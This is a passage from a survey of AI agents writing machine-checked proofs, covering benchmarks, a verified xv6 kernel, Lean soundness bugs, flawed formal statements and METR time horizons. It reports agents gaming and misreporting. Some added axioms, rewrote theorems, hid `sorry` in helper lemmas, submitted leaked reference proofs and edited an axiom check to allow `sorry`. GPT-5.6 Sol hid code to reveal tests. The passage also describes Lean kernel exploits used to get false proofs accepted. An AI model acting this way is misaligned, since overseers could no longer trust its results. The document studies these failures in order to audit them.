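| Vero, 43 tasks | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3 | 26 (CoCo-Prover) | $55 → $25 for the 3 both solved |

On single obligations, a strong model needs little help, and a proof system mostly saves money. A proof system raises a weaker model's score much more, as LEAP did for competition problems. On whole repositories, even the stronger models failed almost completely without a way to organize the work. This is partly because a single unproved obligation fails the task, just as one bad step invalidates the long proof in Stoskopf's example.

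Yao and colleagues think the coding agents also struggled because they kept every obligation in one context. They didn't test this on Vero by removing parts of CoCo-Prover, or try a team of coding agents with a shared graph, like the one that proved Fermat's Last Theorem. So their experiment doesn't show that CoCo-Prover's particular design is necessary.

Some coding agents also cheated on hard problems by assuming an axiom or rewriting the theorem, and Yao and colleagues counted these attempts as failures. Harnesses can block such cheating, and the one in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) bans Rocq's commands for skipping a proof. It also sets a time limit for each tactic.

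Even to write a single proof, an agent has to navigate the project. In two exploratory runs, Lwin found that agents used 51–65% of their tool calls for this and only 10–20% to compile. Missing lemmas were the most common cause of failure for PALM, which chooses a fixed set of lemmas before it writes a proof. An agent that can search for lemmas again after an error has a clear advantage.

### A verified operating system kernel

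Agents have also worked on a complete system. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe using Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system kernel that students extend in lab exercises. The existing kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the Rocq proof has about 1.6 million, roughly 240 for every line of the kernel. The work took 102 days, including building the framework for reasoning about the hardware.

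The main theorem specifies what can appear on the console. For example, if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can only print `hello world` or one of a specified set of errors, such as a failure to start a program when memory runs out. The theorem covers the kernel and several small programs, including the shell. It holds regardless of the order in which eight processor cores take their steps, and through power failures and reboots. Other programs may misbehave, but they can't corrupt the kernel. The proof is about the compiled machine code, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

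The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system ever responds. A computer that printed nothing would satisfy it, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich suggest running the kernel in an emulator to confirm that it produces output. The theorem also doesn't rule out one process reading another's secrets. It depends on a mathematical model of the hardware, which they tested against an emulator, a physical circuit board and a simulated processor. During the work they found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would crash the kernel, and one in the official model of the RISC-V processor.

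The agents wrote the proofs and many of the intermediate specifications, but people did much of the design. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's prompts totaled about three times the length of their paper. They found that agents were good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification, but bad at choosing abstractions and working out invariants for concurrent code.

The project ran into both kinds of bad invariant from the sorting example. The first invariant for user programs assumed that the processor core was awake, which was false because one RISC-V instruction lets a user program put the core to sleep. The agents' first invariants for the file system were true but too weak. They were enough to show that the kernel wouldn't crash, but they didn't connect the data on the disk to files and directories. As a result, the proof for every system call had to deal with individual bytes until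 the researchers forced a redesign.

When the researchers gave an agent a goal that they didn't fully understand, it could spend days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof. In one case, an agent changed the kernel's code and added an axiom to get around a bug it hadn't noticed. The researchers succeeded by discarding the agent's work and starting again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the project took three such attempts each.

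When an agent was stuck, other agents could sometimes find the problem. One agent had spent about two days revising a plan that couldn't work. Two others reviewed its design and exchanged drafts with it about ten times in a few hours, and it then finished the proof in about two hours. Changing existing specifications was the slowest part of the work, because each change could affect many files.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich didn't need to check every intermediate specification because, like the agents' definitions in the Fermat proof, these specifications don't appear in the final theorem. They used ordinary coding agents that shared a git repository and written notes, without a router or a formal graph of goals. In this project, people provided much of the organization that CoCo-Prover gets from its graph.

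### Leaked solutions, short proofs and given specifications

Most of these benchmarks come from public code, so a model's training data may include the proofs. Zhou and colleagues tested for this with Parcas, a Rocq project that appeared online about a month after the release of the DeepSeek model they used. RAIN solved 98 of 100 theorems from Parcas, so its high score on CoqStoq probably doesn't come from memorized proofs alone. The model's training data may still include similar proofs from older projects.

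An agent can also find solutions while it works. In some of Lwin's evaluation runs, agents found the reference proofs online or in other copies of the benchmark on the same computer, and submitted nearly identical ones. Lwin then blocked these routes. During the later Numina-Lean-Agent run, agents on 26 of 86 audited tasks tried 425 times to reach public code-hosting sites, and the network filter refused every request. It isn't clear whether any of these agents would have found a solution.

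Most of the proofs are also short. In Zhou and colleagues' sample, the human proofs of 89 of the 100 theorems had at most 30 steps. RAIN's success rate per attempt was 96% on these theorems and 52% on the other 11. The five theorems it never solved all came from the formal proof of the four-colour theorem, which uses an unusually compact style. Lwin reports two larger projects with GPT-6 Astra, but these are single successes, and the bigger one, with about 28,600 lines of Lean, needed strategic guidance from a person.

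These comparisons don't include changes to a program after its proof is finished, so they don't measure how well agents repair proofs as software evolves. People also supplied the statements in all of them except CLEVER, where agents write specifications too. For 159 of CLEVER's 161 problems, Claude wrote at least one specification over three runs that it judged acceptable, and Sosso and colleagues inspected its judgements and found them reliable. But CLEVER's problems are single functions with short descriptions. For xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to decide which commands the theorem should cover, which errors it should allow, and what it should guarantee after a user runs an untrusted program.

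## Audits of machine-written proofs

No tool could have determined whether Kaashoek and Zeldovich had chosen the right specification for xv6, but tools can do much more to establish that a proof is valid. Rute and Hernández (2025) discussed on the Lean chat forum in December 2025 how far Lean can be trusted when someone is trying to make it accept an invalid proof. Hernández distinguished this problem from statement fidelity, which is whether the formal statement expresses what was intended.

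### From a successful compile to a second kernel

A clean compile rules out gaps in a theorem's own proof and honest bugs in tactics, but not a `sorry` in a file that the theorem relies on. The command `#print axioms` finds those gaps too, and lists them as an axiom named `sorryAx`. Ordinary Mathlib proofs use at most three axioms:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
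- `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal when a construction groups them into classes.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one.

Anything else needs an explanation. It may be a published theorem that the author assumed on purpose, as Axiom Math did when it extended the Riemann proof. It may also mean that Lean ran a compiled program and accepted its output without checking it, as in the nonsense "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits found the flaw behind that proof while testing a code-review tool with GPT-5.6. The flaw was not in the kernel, but it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

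The axiom list can be compromised because Lean prints it after running the author's files. Malicious code in those files could add an unchecked theorem or change how Lean interprets the statement. The tool lean4checker catches simple tricks by replaying the compiled proofs through the kernel. But it relies on the compiled files being in the correct format, and a hostile project may have compromised the computer before lean4checker runs.

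Comparator is the tool for such cases. Its documentation, Reservoir's *Comparator*, calls the file with the trusted statement the "challenge" and the AI's file the "solution". Comparator takes these steps:

1. It builds both files in a sandbox and exports the results as data.
2. It checks that the statement, and every definition the statement uses, is the same in both exports.
3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
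4. It replays the exported proof in Lean's kernel and, if the user turns this option on, in nanoda.

The user must not have compiled the solution on the same machine beforehand, because compiling it could have altered the challenge file. Tools like this are recent. In May 2025, Rute (2025) was still asking on the forum for a secure program that compares statements and traces axioms. He was willing to accept a few false rejections but no false approvals.

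Comparator can't fully check challenges that leave a definition for the solver to fill in. For example, a challenge may ask whether a conjecture is true, and the solver must supply an answer and prove it equivalent to the conjecture. The solver can give the conjecture itself as the answer, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator's developers therefore want an additional check of every such solution, possibly by a person.

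Replaying a proof in nanoda helps because Chris Bailey wrote that kernel independently of Lean's official one, so the two are unlikely to contain the same mistake. Lean4lean is less useful as a second check because it is a translation of the official kernel into Lean, and according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, it probably shares some of the official kernel's bugs.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

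The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

The Lean developers published a postmortem, and the forum user skybrian reproduces its main passages in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel mishandled nested data types, such as a tree made of a label and a list of smaller trees. To process such a type, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. Some types have a "phantom" parameter, which none of their data uses. The kernel dropped phantom parameters from the auxiliary type and so never checked the expressions supplied for them. An author could supply a meaningless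 expression and use it to derive `False`, from which any statement follows, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that reads source files checks these parameters itself. Exploiting it required a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel.

Nanoda did check the parameter, but it had an unrelated bug that left a type name unverified in expressions that extract one component from a larger object. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, and a fix had been available for a week, but the older version accepted the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

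On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers pushed a fix within an hour, Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and a patched version of Lean came out the same day. The Lean Language Reference's release note, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), confirms that the bug worked even against comparator and advises anyone who checks untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well.

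Both bugs were in nested types and the built-in way of extracting components, which the Lean 4 kernel gained for speed, according to *Lean4Lean* (2024). The paper adds that a new external checker was needed partly because the old ones no longer worked after the redesign. Some soundness bugs had already appeared by then. Other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had such bugs too, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out.

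More bugs came to light that summer, largely because people pointed AI models at the kernel:

- The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol a few days before the Collatz episode. It didn't affect comparator.
- The August release notes, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), list five soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five could get past comparator if the user didn't also run a checker such as nanoda.
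- In September, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reported three more, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with internal models. Nanoda also accepted the false proof from one of them.

All three September bugs required deliberately constructed input, so they give little reason to doubt a proof written in good faith. The risk is greater when an AI system has a strong incentive to get a proof accepted. Checking a proof with two kernels protects well against accidents, but someone looking for a weakness can search for a pair of bugs that work together, as the Collatz proof showed. Breitner's con-leche, which comes with a proof of its own correctness, protects against this better than a third ordinary checker would.

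*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* includes a prediction, now the subject of a bet, that within a year a false Lean proof will survive both human and AI review. Everyone who reviewed Kumar's disproof, including Claude, spotted the trick, but a disproof of a famous conjecture attracts unusually careful readers.

### A valid proof that proves nothing

A proof can pass every one of these checks honestly and still be worthless. Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Here is an invented attempt to state it in Lean, with a complete proof:

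```lean
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : ∀ k : ℕ, n = 2 * k) (hn : 2 < n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n := by
  have h0 := h 0
  omega
```

The hypothesis `h` is meant to require that n is even, so that n = 2k for some whole number k. But it uses ∀ ("for all") where it should use ∃ ("there exists"), so n has to equal 2k for every k. Taking k = 0 gives n = 0, which contradicts the other hypothesis, that n is greater than 2. The theorem is therefore true only because no number satisfies both hypotheses. The tactic `omega`, which handles simple arithmetic, finds the contradiction immediately.

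Lean compiles the proof without a warning, and the proof uses only standard axioms. Comparator and nanoda would accept it too if the trusted file contained the same mistake. Asking for one example that satisfies all the hypotheses is an easy way to catch the error. The number 4 should qualify, but it fails at k = 0. A two-line proof of a famous open problem is another warning sign.

An error like this in the middle of a project only wastes time, as the false lemmas in the Fermat run did, because no later proof can establish the contradictory hypotheses. If the error is in the final statement, no later proof will expose it.

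Contradictions are harder to see inside definitions. A theorem may begin "for every space of type C", where C requires properties that no space can have all at once. The theorem statement itself still looks reasonable.

### How often the statement is wrong

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI translations compile but change the meaning. They gave 227 statements from four university textbooks to an agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search for lemmas and read Lean's errors. The agent produced Lean code that compiled for 198 of them. Two language models then graded each translation, and 131 got at least 9 out of 10 from both.

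Three people reviewed the other 67 without knowing the grades, and at least two of them judged 54 to be wrong. So at least 27% of the statements Lean had accepted did not match the textbook's meaning. An expert also checked 70 translations that both models had accepted and found three wrong, so the true share of wrong statements is probably about 30%.

Lean's error messages contributed to this. They were the main reason the agent got more statements to compile, but nearly half of the additional statements failed the faithfulness test. An agent that edits a statement until the errors stop can easily remove or change the hypothesis that caused them.

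Newer models do much better. With a single attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83% of their statements accepted by GPT-5.2, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2 itself. Two AI models reviewed the newer models' 54 rejected translations and found real errors in only 4. One reviewer was Claude Opus 5.5, which was therefore partly judging its own work, although Zhang and colleagues had tested the review method against human judgements. Textbook statements are also easier to translate than research statements, because Mathlib already has most of the definitions.

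People make these mistakes as well. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing Lean statements of the main theorems of 50 recent papers in the *Annals*, a leading mathematics journal. Experienced Lean users reviewed each statement in depth. The team then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for errors, including by searching for suspiciously easy proofs. This turned up mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements.

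The models also found that seven papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the printed theorem was false. One theorem bounds a positive quantity above by a multiple of log ℓ, where ℓ is a whole number, and this fails when ℓ = 1 because log 1 = 0. Any specialist would assume that ℓ is at least 2, but Lean checks the statement as written.

The table puts these figures beside others, including those for CLEVER, the programming benchmark that Sosso and colleagues examined.

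| Statements | Written by | Checked | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook statements | agent with GPT-5.2 | 198 that compiled | 54 |
| Textbook statements | Aristotle | 53 that compiled | 6 |
| Textbook statements | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | 54 that GPT-5.2 rejected | 4 |
| *Annals* theorems | mathematicians | 50 | 11 |
| Formal Conjectures, a collection of mostly open problems | its contributors | 3,604 | 511 corrections |
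| CLEVER specifications | the benchmark's developers | 161 | 80 arguably wrong |

The rows are not a ranking, because the material varies in difficulty and the reviewers used different standards. Some statements in Formal Conjectures may have needed several corrections, and others may contain errors that nobody has noticed. Reviewers also disagree about what counts as faithful. In one of Zhang and colleagues' audits, agreement between pairs of the three reviewers ranged from 76% to 91% of cases.

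### Passing the test without doing the job

Some failures look more like gaming the success criterion than like mistranslation. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes an automatic pipeline whose success criterion was a file that compiles without a `sorry`. In the first run, all five formalizations were empty files, which met that criterion. After the developers tightened the rules, the system wrote a correct definition but left out the theorem. In another case, it formalized only one direction of an "if and only if" statement. The paper doesn't give an error rate, so these examples don't show how often such failures occur.

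Agents in the AutoformBot project did similar things on a larger scale. Rammal and colleagues report that worker agents introduced axioms deep in the code, weakened statements and moved a `sorry` into a helper lemma where a reviewer might not look. When the reviewers became stricter, the workers hid these shortcuts more subtly. In the most damaging cases, a worker gave a complicated object, such as a manifold, an oversimplified definition, so many later theorems were about the wrong object.

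A text search for `sorry` misses most of this. AutoformBot builds a graph of dependencies between declarations, and a program marks suspicious patterns in it, such as empty definitions and assumptions hidden inside a type. The AI judges can query the graph to trace a problem to its source. Rammal and colleagues don't say how many attempts at cheating got through.

It is hard to say whether an agent that does this intends to deceive, but the answer hardly matters for an audit. The auditor can take the same measures as against an honest mistake, except that they can't assume errors will be in obvious places.

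### Code that other people can use

Even a correct proof of the right statement may be of little use to anyone else. Hariharan and colleagues found several problems in Gauss's sphere-packing code besides its repetition. Gauss introduced many small definitions but few of the basic lemmas about them that later users would need. Some of its proofs run to hundreds of lines, which makes them slow to compile and hard to repair. Others prove facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2, or special cases of theorems already in Mathlib.

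Cutting the code to 60,000 lines was harder than generating it, and the cleanup isn't finished. One remaining job is to generalize a theorem about moving the path of an integral, which Gauss proved only for the particular shapes that the proof needed.

Gauss also proved a general theorem about spaces of modular forms that the main result didn't strictly need. The theorem appeared in the blueprint as a natural corollary. An agent with a good blueprint can evidently produce some reusable mathematics.

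Shortening code does not necessarily make it reusable. The compact version of the Riemann proof is much easier to check than the original, but its brevity is little help to someone who wants to cite one of its lemmas.

Some of the checking can be automated. Since September 2026, Lean's build tool has been able to output style problems in a machine-readable format, so a project can track them over time. This works for problems like unused variables, but someone still has to judge whether a definition is general enough.

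### What a person still has to read

Critics of the Riemann proof objected that no human understood it, which is also true of most large machine-written proofs. The usual reply is that people need to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses, not all 17 million lines. This is a very good reply for the Riemann hypothesis and Fermat's Last Theorem, because their statements are short and use familiar concepts.

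The argument that an auditor needs to read only the definitions is less convincing for most current research. Browning and colleagues went through all 207 *Annals* papers from 2020 to mid-2026 and estimated how hard it would be to state each paper's main theorem in Lean. Only 40 of the theorems could be stated with existing Mathlib definitions, and 30 needed definitions that would be a major research project to write. For many theorems in symplectic geometry or about Shimura varieties, the auditor would have to read a large amount of new code just to check the definitions.

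Reading is also less reliable than the reply assumes, since the 11 errors survived expert review. Sometimes even the original paper doesn't settle the question. Browning and colleagues found that authors write "Fourier transform" or "solution" of a differential equation without specifying which of several definitions they mean, because specialists can usually tell from context. The team had to ask some authors which they meant.

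People can reduce the risk by writing the final statement themselves. In the discussion *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, one commenter describes using as little AI help as possible for top-level statements. The *Annals* team's experience suggests adding an AI audit afterwards. The models caught errors that people had missed, and people then reviewed every problem the models reported.

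With software, a short and readable theorem may also cover less than people assume. *Who watches the watchers* discusses lean-zip, a data-compression program that ten agents built and proved correct. One of the program's main theorems concerns decompressing data that it has compressed. On its own, a theorem that you get your data back would also be true of a "compressor" that leaves the data unchanged, and a reader could understand such a theorem without noticing that it doesn't require the data to get smaller.

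Finally, the reply applies only when there is a final statement. In a library, other people will build on every public lemma and definition, so an error in any of them matters. ATLAS has more than 45,000 declarations from 26 books, and human experts checked the statements from only one of those books.

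## How long and how independent these runs are

An audit of a finished proof doesn't show how the proof was produced. The same proof could come from one agent that worked alone for a week or from thousands of short runs with a person checking in every morning. A headline figure such as "eleven days" could describe either case, so it is weak evidence of how much autonomy the work required.

### Three ways to measure time

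Companies usually report wall-clock time, which runs from the start of a project to its end. An agent's working time is how long a single session lasts before it finishes, fails or hands over. Skilled-human time is how long an expert would need for the same job.

A run can last for days even if each agent session is short or the system is idle for much of the time. RepoProver worked on its textbook for a week, but its average session lasted only 55 model calls. The Rocq experiment on the 2025 Putnam problems took 51.6 hours from start to finish, but Stoskopf lists 17.7 hours of active compute, so the system was apparently idle for about two-thirds of that time. Its 12,427 tool calls come to about 88 for each of the 141 subagents.

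Some single problems need long runs. According to Stoskopf, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 Putnam problems within 9 hours, but its longest successful run took about 53 hours.

A project in quantum complexity theory has unusually complete records. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes FormalFlow, which coordinates agents through a shared GitHub repository much as RepoProver does. MIP\* = RE is a theorem about what a referee can verify by questioning two provers who share quantum entanglement. In 63 days, agents formalized a hundred-page proof that the theorem relies on, writing all 126,367 lines of Lean.

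Newer models then formalized a second part of the theorem in 298.5 hours, or about twelve days. GPT-6 Astra sessions assigned tasks to parallel subagents and merged 261 changes, one every 69 minutes on average, so most individual jobs were probably much shorter than the twelve-day project.

### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measurements in skilled-human time come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models software tasks and compares the results with how long the tasks take people. It then fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task that takes people time t is

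1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model completes 80% of three-hour tasks.

Two numbers can't describe the whole curve well. METR (2026) explains in a note on the method's limitations that a model that gets better at the tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon. In its example, β drops to 0.7 because the model now solves a few very long tasks, and the 80% horizon falls from 3 hours to about 1.7 hours, although the model hasn't become worse at anything.

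METR estimates the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind both AutoformBot and the Rocq experiment, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to locate its limit, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones in the suite. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The suite has few very long tasks, and METR often had to guess how long people would need for them (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

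METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the time horizon of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warns that measurements above that length were unreliable with the existing tasks. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and still finds exponential improvement in some capabilities.

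METR's (2026) estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon also depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

Even an accurate time horizon is an uneven scale of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The reanalysis found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

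### Why horizons don't carry over to proofs

A 12-hour horizon applies to one agent on one task, so a model can contribute to much larger projects made up of many small tasks. AutoformBot, for example, formalized most of a textbook with Opus 4.6. If people would need 50 working years of 2,000 hours each to write the Fermat proof (an invented figure), that would be 100,000 hours in total, but only about 3.4 hours for each of its 29,511 cards.

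The human times in METR's suite are also for software tasks, and formal proofs may take people longer than programming tasks that are equally hard for an AI. The sphere-packing team had expected to need six months for work that Gauss did in five days.

Lean also lets an agent check at any time whether its proof is complete. On METR's tasks, an agent can't be sure it has finished because the tests are hidden. This suggests that time horizons could be longer on proof work than on software.

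Other differences point the opposite way. *Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks are unrealistic. The tasks can all be scored automatically, and none involves working with other autonomous agents, which METR thinks would probably make them harder. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That seems too strong, but large formalizations do have the features these tasks lack. Agents in these projects have to share definitions, and no automatic test can judge whether a definition is good.

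METR reports that AI performance drops substantially when it scores work as a whole instead of with an algorithm. Newsroom America reports that, in the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI completes reliably inside these companies are much shorter than METR's trend would predict, and that the gap is growing.

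So a time horizon measured on software tasks probably underestimates agents' ability to prove a well-stated lemma and overestimates their ability to design the theory around it.

### The arithmetic of checked steps

Agents with limited reliability can finish long proofs because each step is checked. Suppose a theorem needs 50 lemmas and an agent proves each one correctly 90% of the time. As in Stoskopf's example, one unchecked pass rarely works, because the probability that all 50 are right is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. An agent that learned only whether the whole proof was correct would need about 194 passes on average, or roughly 9,700 lemma attempts.

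If Lean checks each lemma separately, the agent only has to retry the ones that failed. If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, a theorem with 50 lemmas takes about 56 attempts on average (50/0.9). With a limit of three attempts per lemma, the agent still proves the whole theorem about 95% of the time.

By the same calculation, fifty agents with one lemma each would still make about 56 attempts in total, but they would prove all the lemmas in about 2.4 rounds on average. They don't have to wait for each other if they can import a statement before anyone has proved it, as on Prove2Me.

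This is a simplified model, and it depends on three assumptions.

Every lemma on the list has to be true and useful, and retrying a false one only wastes money. If each lemma has a 1% chance of being false or useless, a list of 50 contains at least one bad lemma about 40% of the time.

The model also treats attempts as independent. If the agent always proves 45 of the lemmas and never proves the other five, its average success rate is still 90%, but retrying will never finish the proof. Gemini's single-shot results on LEAP's benchmark look more like this case.

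Finally, the checker has to detect every failure. Lean does this for proofs but not for statements, as Lu and colleagues' project shows. On 29 April 2026, 114 of the 283 statements in the blueprint were not fully formalized, even though only the main theorem still had a `sorry`. Some agents had assumed that an object existed instead of constructing it, which let their proofs compile but left the hard part to whoever used the lemma next.

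One lemma was supposed to provide projectors, a kind of quantum measurement, close to a given measurement on the same space. An early version allowed a trivial projector on an unrelated one-dimensional space. Lean accepted the proof, but the next stage of the argument couldn't use the result. Another agent defined an operator as the expression it was supposed to equal, which made the equation true by definition, and reviewers didn't notice for 29 days.

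When agents restored the correct statements, the number of `sorry`s rose from one to ten. This was progress, because the earlier count had left out most of the remaining work. The agents closed the last `sorry` on 23 May.

### A theory of provers that can't go back

In their ICML paper *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works*, Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026) give a more general account. They define statistical provability as the probability that a prover finds a proof within a fixed number of calls to the checker, averaged over the problems it actually receives.

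In their model, a prover looks at the open goals and Lean's messages, scores the possible next steps, and takes the one with the highest score. A perfect score would equal the chance of still finishing the proof after that step if every later choice were the best possible. Suppose every score is wrong by at most ε. The prover may then overrate the step it takes by ε and underrate the best one by ε, so each choice costs it at most 2ε in its chance of success. Adding these losses over the whole run gives

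lost success ≤ 2 × ε × L,

where L is the average number of calls before the prover finishes or runs out of budget. The lost success is the gap between this prover and the best possible one with the same budget.

With ε = 0.01 and L = 20, the prover loses at most 40 percentage points. Halving L to 10 halves the limit to 20 points. L includes failed runs at their full length, so if a prover solves half its problems in 10 calls and gives up on the rest after 100, L is 55. The limit is then above 100 points, which is more than any prover could lose.

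The result helps explain why splitting a theorem into lemmas is useful, since any method that shortens proofs reduces the loss even if the model's judgement stays the same. Improving the judgement can take much more data. In Sonoda and colleagues' approximation, the error ε shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+2)), where n is the amount of training data and d is roughly the number of ways the relevant proof situations vary. If d is 4, halving the error takes 64 times as much data.

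The theory also covers valid steps that lead to a dead end, which the 50-lemma calculation leaves out. Lean accepts these steps, and the prover in the model never backtracks, so one of them early on can ruin the whole run.

Real agents backtrack, repair proofs and work in teams, all of which Sonoda and colleagues list as outside their analysis. They also assume that the prover always has a best next step among those it considers. They have not yet estimated ε from the logs of a real prover, so the formula doesn't predict how long an agent can work. It gives only an upper limit on the damage, so it doesn't imply that long proofs have to fail.

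### How much work goes into one theorem

If large projects consist of many small tasks, the published totals should work out to few tokens per task. The table divides the number of tokens the models wrote by the number of pieces they completed.

| Project | Tokens written | Pieces completed | Tokens per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grinberg's textbook (RepoProver) | 561 million | 5,900 declarations | about 95,000 |
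| Fermat's Last Theorem | 6 billion | 29,511 cards | about 200,000 |
| First part of MIP\* = RE | 86 million | 1,790 merged changes | about 48,000 |
| Zeros of the zeta function | 31 million | 1 new bound | 31 million |

The pieces differ in kind, so only their orders of magnitude are comparable. The MIP\* = RE total includes some preparatory work but leaves out many automated runs.

RepoProver used 30,000 runs, or about five per declaration. On average, about 1.5 of the five were proof attempts, 1.1 were maintenance, and 2.3 were reviews. Each run produced about 19,000 tokens, and an average Fermat card took as many tokens as ten of these runs. Cards are large, with an average of 18 smaller lemmas in each proof file.

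These averages support the idea that most of the work came in pieces that fit into one or a few sessions. But the pieces varied widely. One Fermat card needed a 7,300-line proof, and the cost per statement in AutoformBot's books varied about two-hundredfold. The zeta result couldn't be divided up in the same way, since nobody knew in advance which lemmas would lead to a better bound.

Short sessions also require more reading, because each new session has to catch up on the project. In the first MIP\* = RE run, the models read about 350 tokens for every token they wrote, though 91% of that reading came from a cache. Lu and colleagues put the total at about 238,000 tokens per line of Lean. The second run used about 115,000 per line, probably in part because it had newer models and an existing library to build on.

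### How often people step in

Far less is known about human input. Most project reports give only a rough description of it, such as a few messages a day for AutoformBot. Anthropic's zeta-function transcripts are a rare exception.

Lu and colleagues report what people decided but not how often they intervened. People set the milestones, checked the final statement and ruled on 25 notes about apparent mismatches between the Lean code and the published paper. Between these decisions, if a session was about to stop and wait for a person, the harness prompted it to continue until it had "real evidence" that the goal was met. If five automatic repair commits in a row failed to settle a change, the harness passed the problem to a person.

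The project's public history can't supply the missing information, because counting human messages by account name would greatly overestimate them. Language models wrote all the commits, but Git attributes 83% of them to human accounts because agents running on a developer's computer used that developer's login. Agents also posted hundreds of review replies under human names.

Jiang and colleagues argue that reports on AI mathematics should include the human interventions, resources used and review history as well as the result. It would also be useful to report the time spent. METR notes that estimating how much faster people work from a time horizon requires knowing how long they spend writing prompts, waiting and checking output, and that measuring this takes something like screen recordings.

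Unattended sessions also need limits on what they can change. On 20 May, an automatic repair session couldn't get a build to pass, so it edited the axiom check to allow `sorry`. An audit caught the edit fourteen minutes later, before it reached the main branch. The harness already kept agents from changing the instructions for reviewing their own work, but it didn't protect the axiom check.

### Two readings of the long runs

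Leading formal proof projects may now need agents that can work autonomously over long periods. Individual proofs may be short, but somebody has to choose the definitions, notice when two lemmas don't fit together and redesign part of the plan, and mistakes can take weeks to show up. In the first MIP\* = RE run, 292 of the 725 tasks on the issue list were follow-up work discovered during the project. In the second run, the coordinating sessions used about a fifth of all tokens. RepoProver's maintainer agents used more than half. Claude's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project. Lu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is shifting from proving lemmas to keeping statements faithful and making the results fit together.

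A shared graph and a checker may remove the need for any agent to work for long. FormalFlow keeps its memory over months in repository files. Each session starts without the earlier conversations and reads the blueprint, open tasks and notes. AutoformBot's orchestrator did run for a long time, and it got worse as it went on. DeepMind's plain loop, which regularly restarts with an empty context, solved the same nine Erdős problems as the full agent.

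Planning can be a short task too. To repair the MIP\* = RE statements, the harness kept starting sessions with instructions to compare the Lean code with the paper and record every mismatch, until a pass found nothing new. This way, the repair didn't depend on one agent remembering the whole project.

The second reading explains the proving better. A model with a measured horizon of about 12 hours could work on projects that lasted weeks, and the arithmetic of checked steps shows why. The reading is less convincing about planning. A graph is useful only if it is correct, and in the MIP\* = RE project agents had marked faulty statements as complete. People also launched the repair passes and settled the disputed cases, so they did part of the long-term planning.

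An experiment could distinguish between the two readings. Two teams of agents would formalize the same research paper, which uses definitions that Mathlib lacks, without a blueprint. Both teams would have the same model, token budget, dependency graph and checker, and would receive no human messages after the start. In one team, every session, including the planners', would end after an hour, and only files would survive. In the other, the planners could keep their context for as long as they chose. The experiment would need several papers, because one success or failure could be luck.

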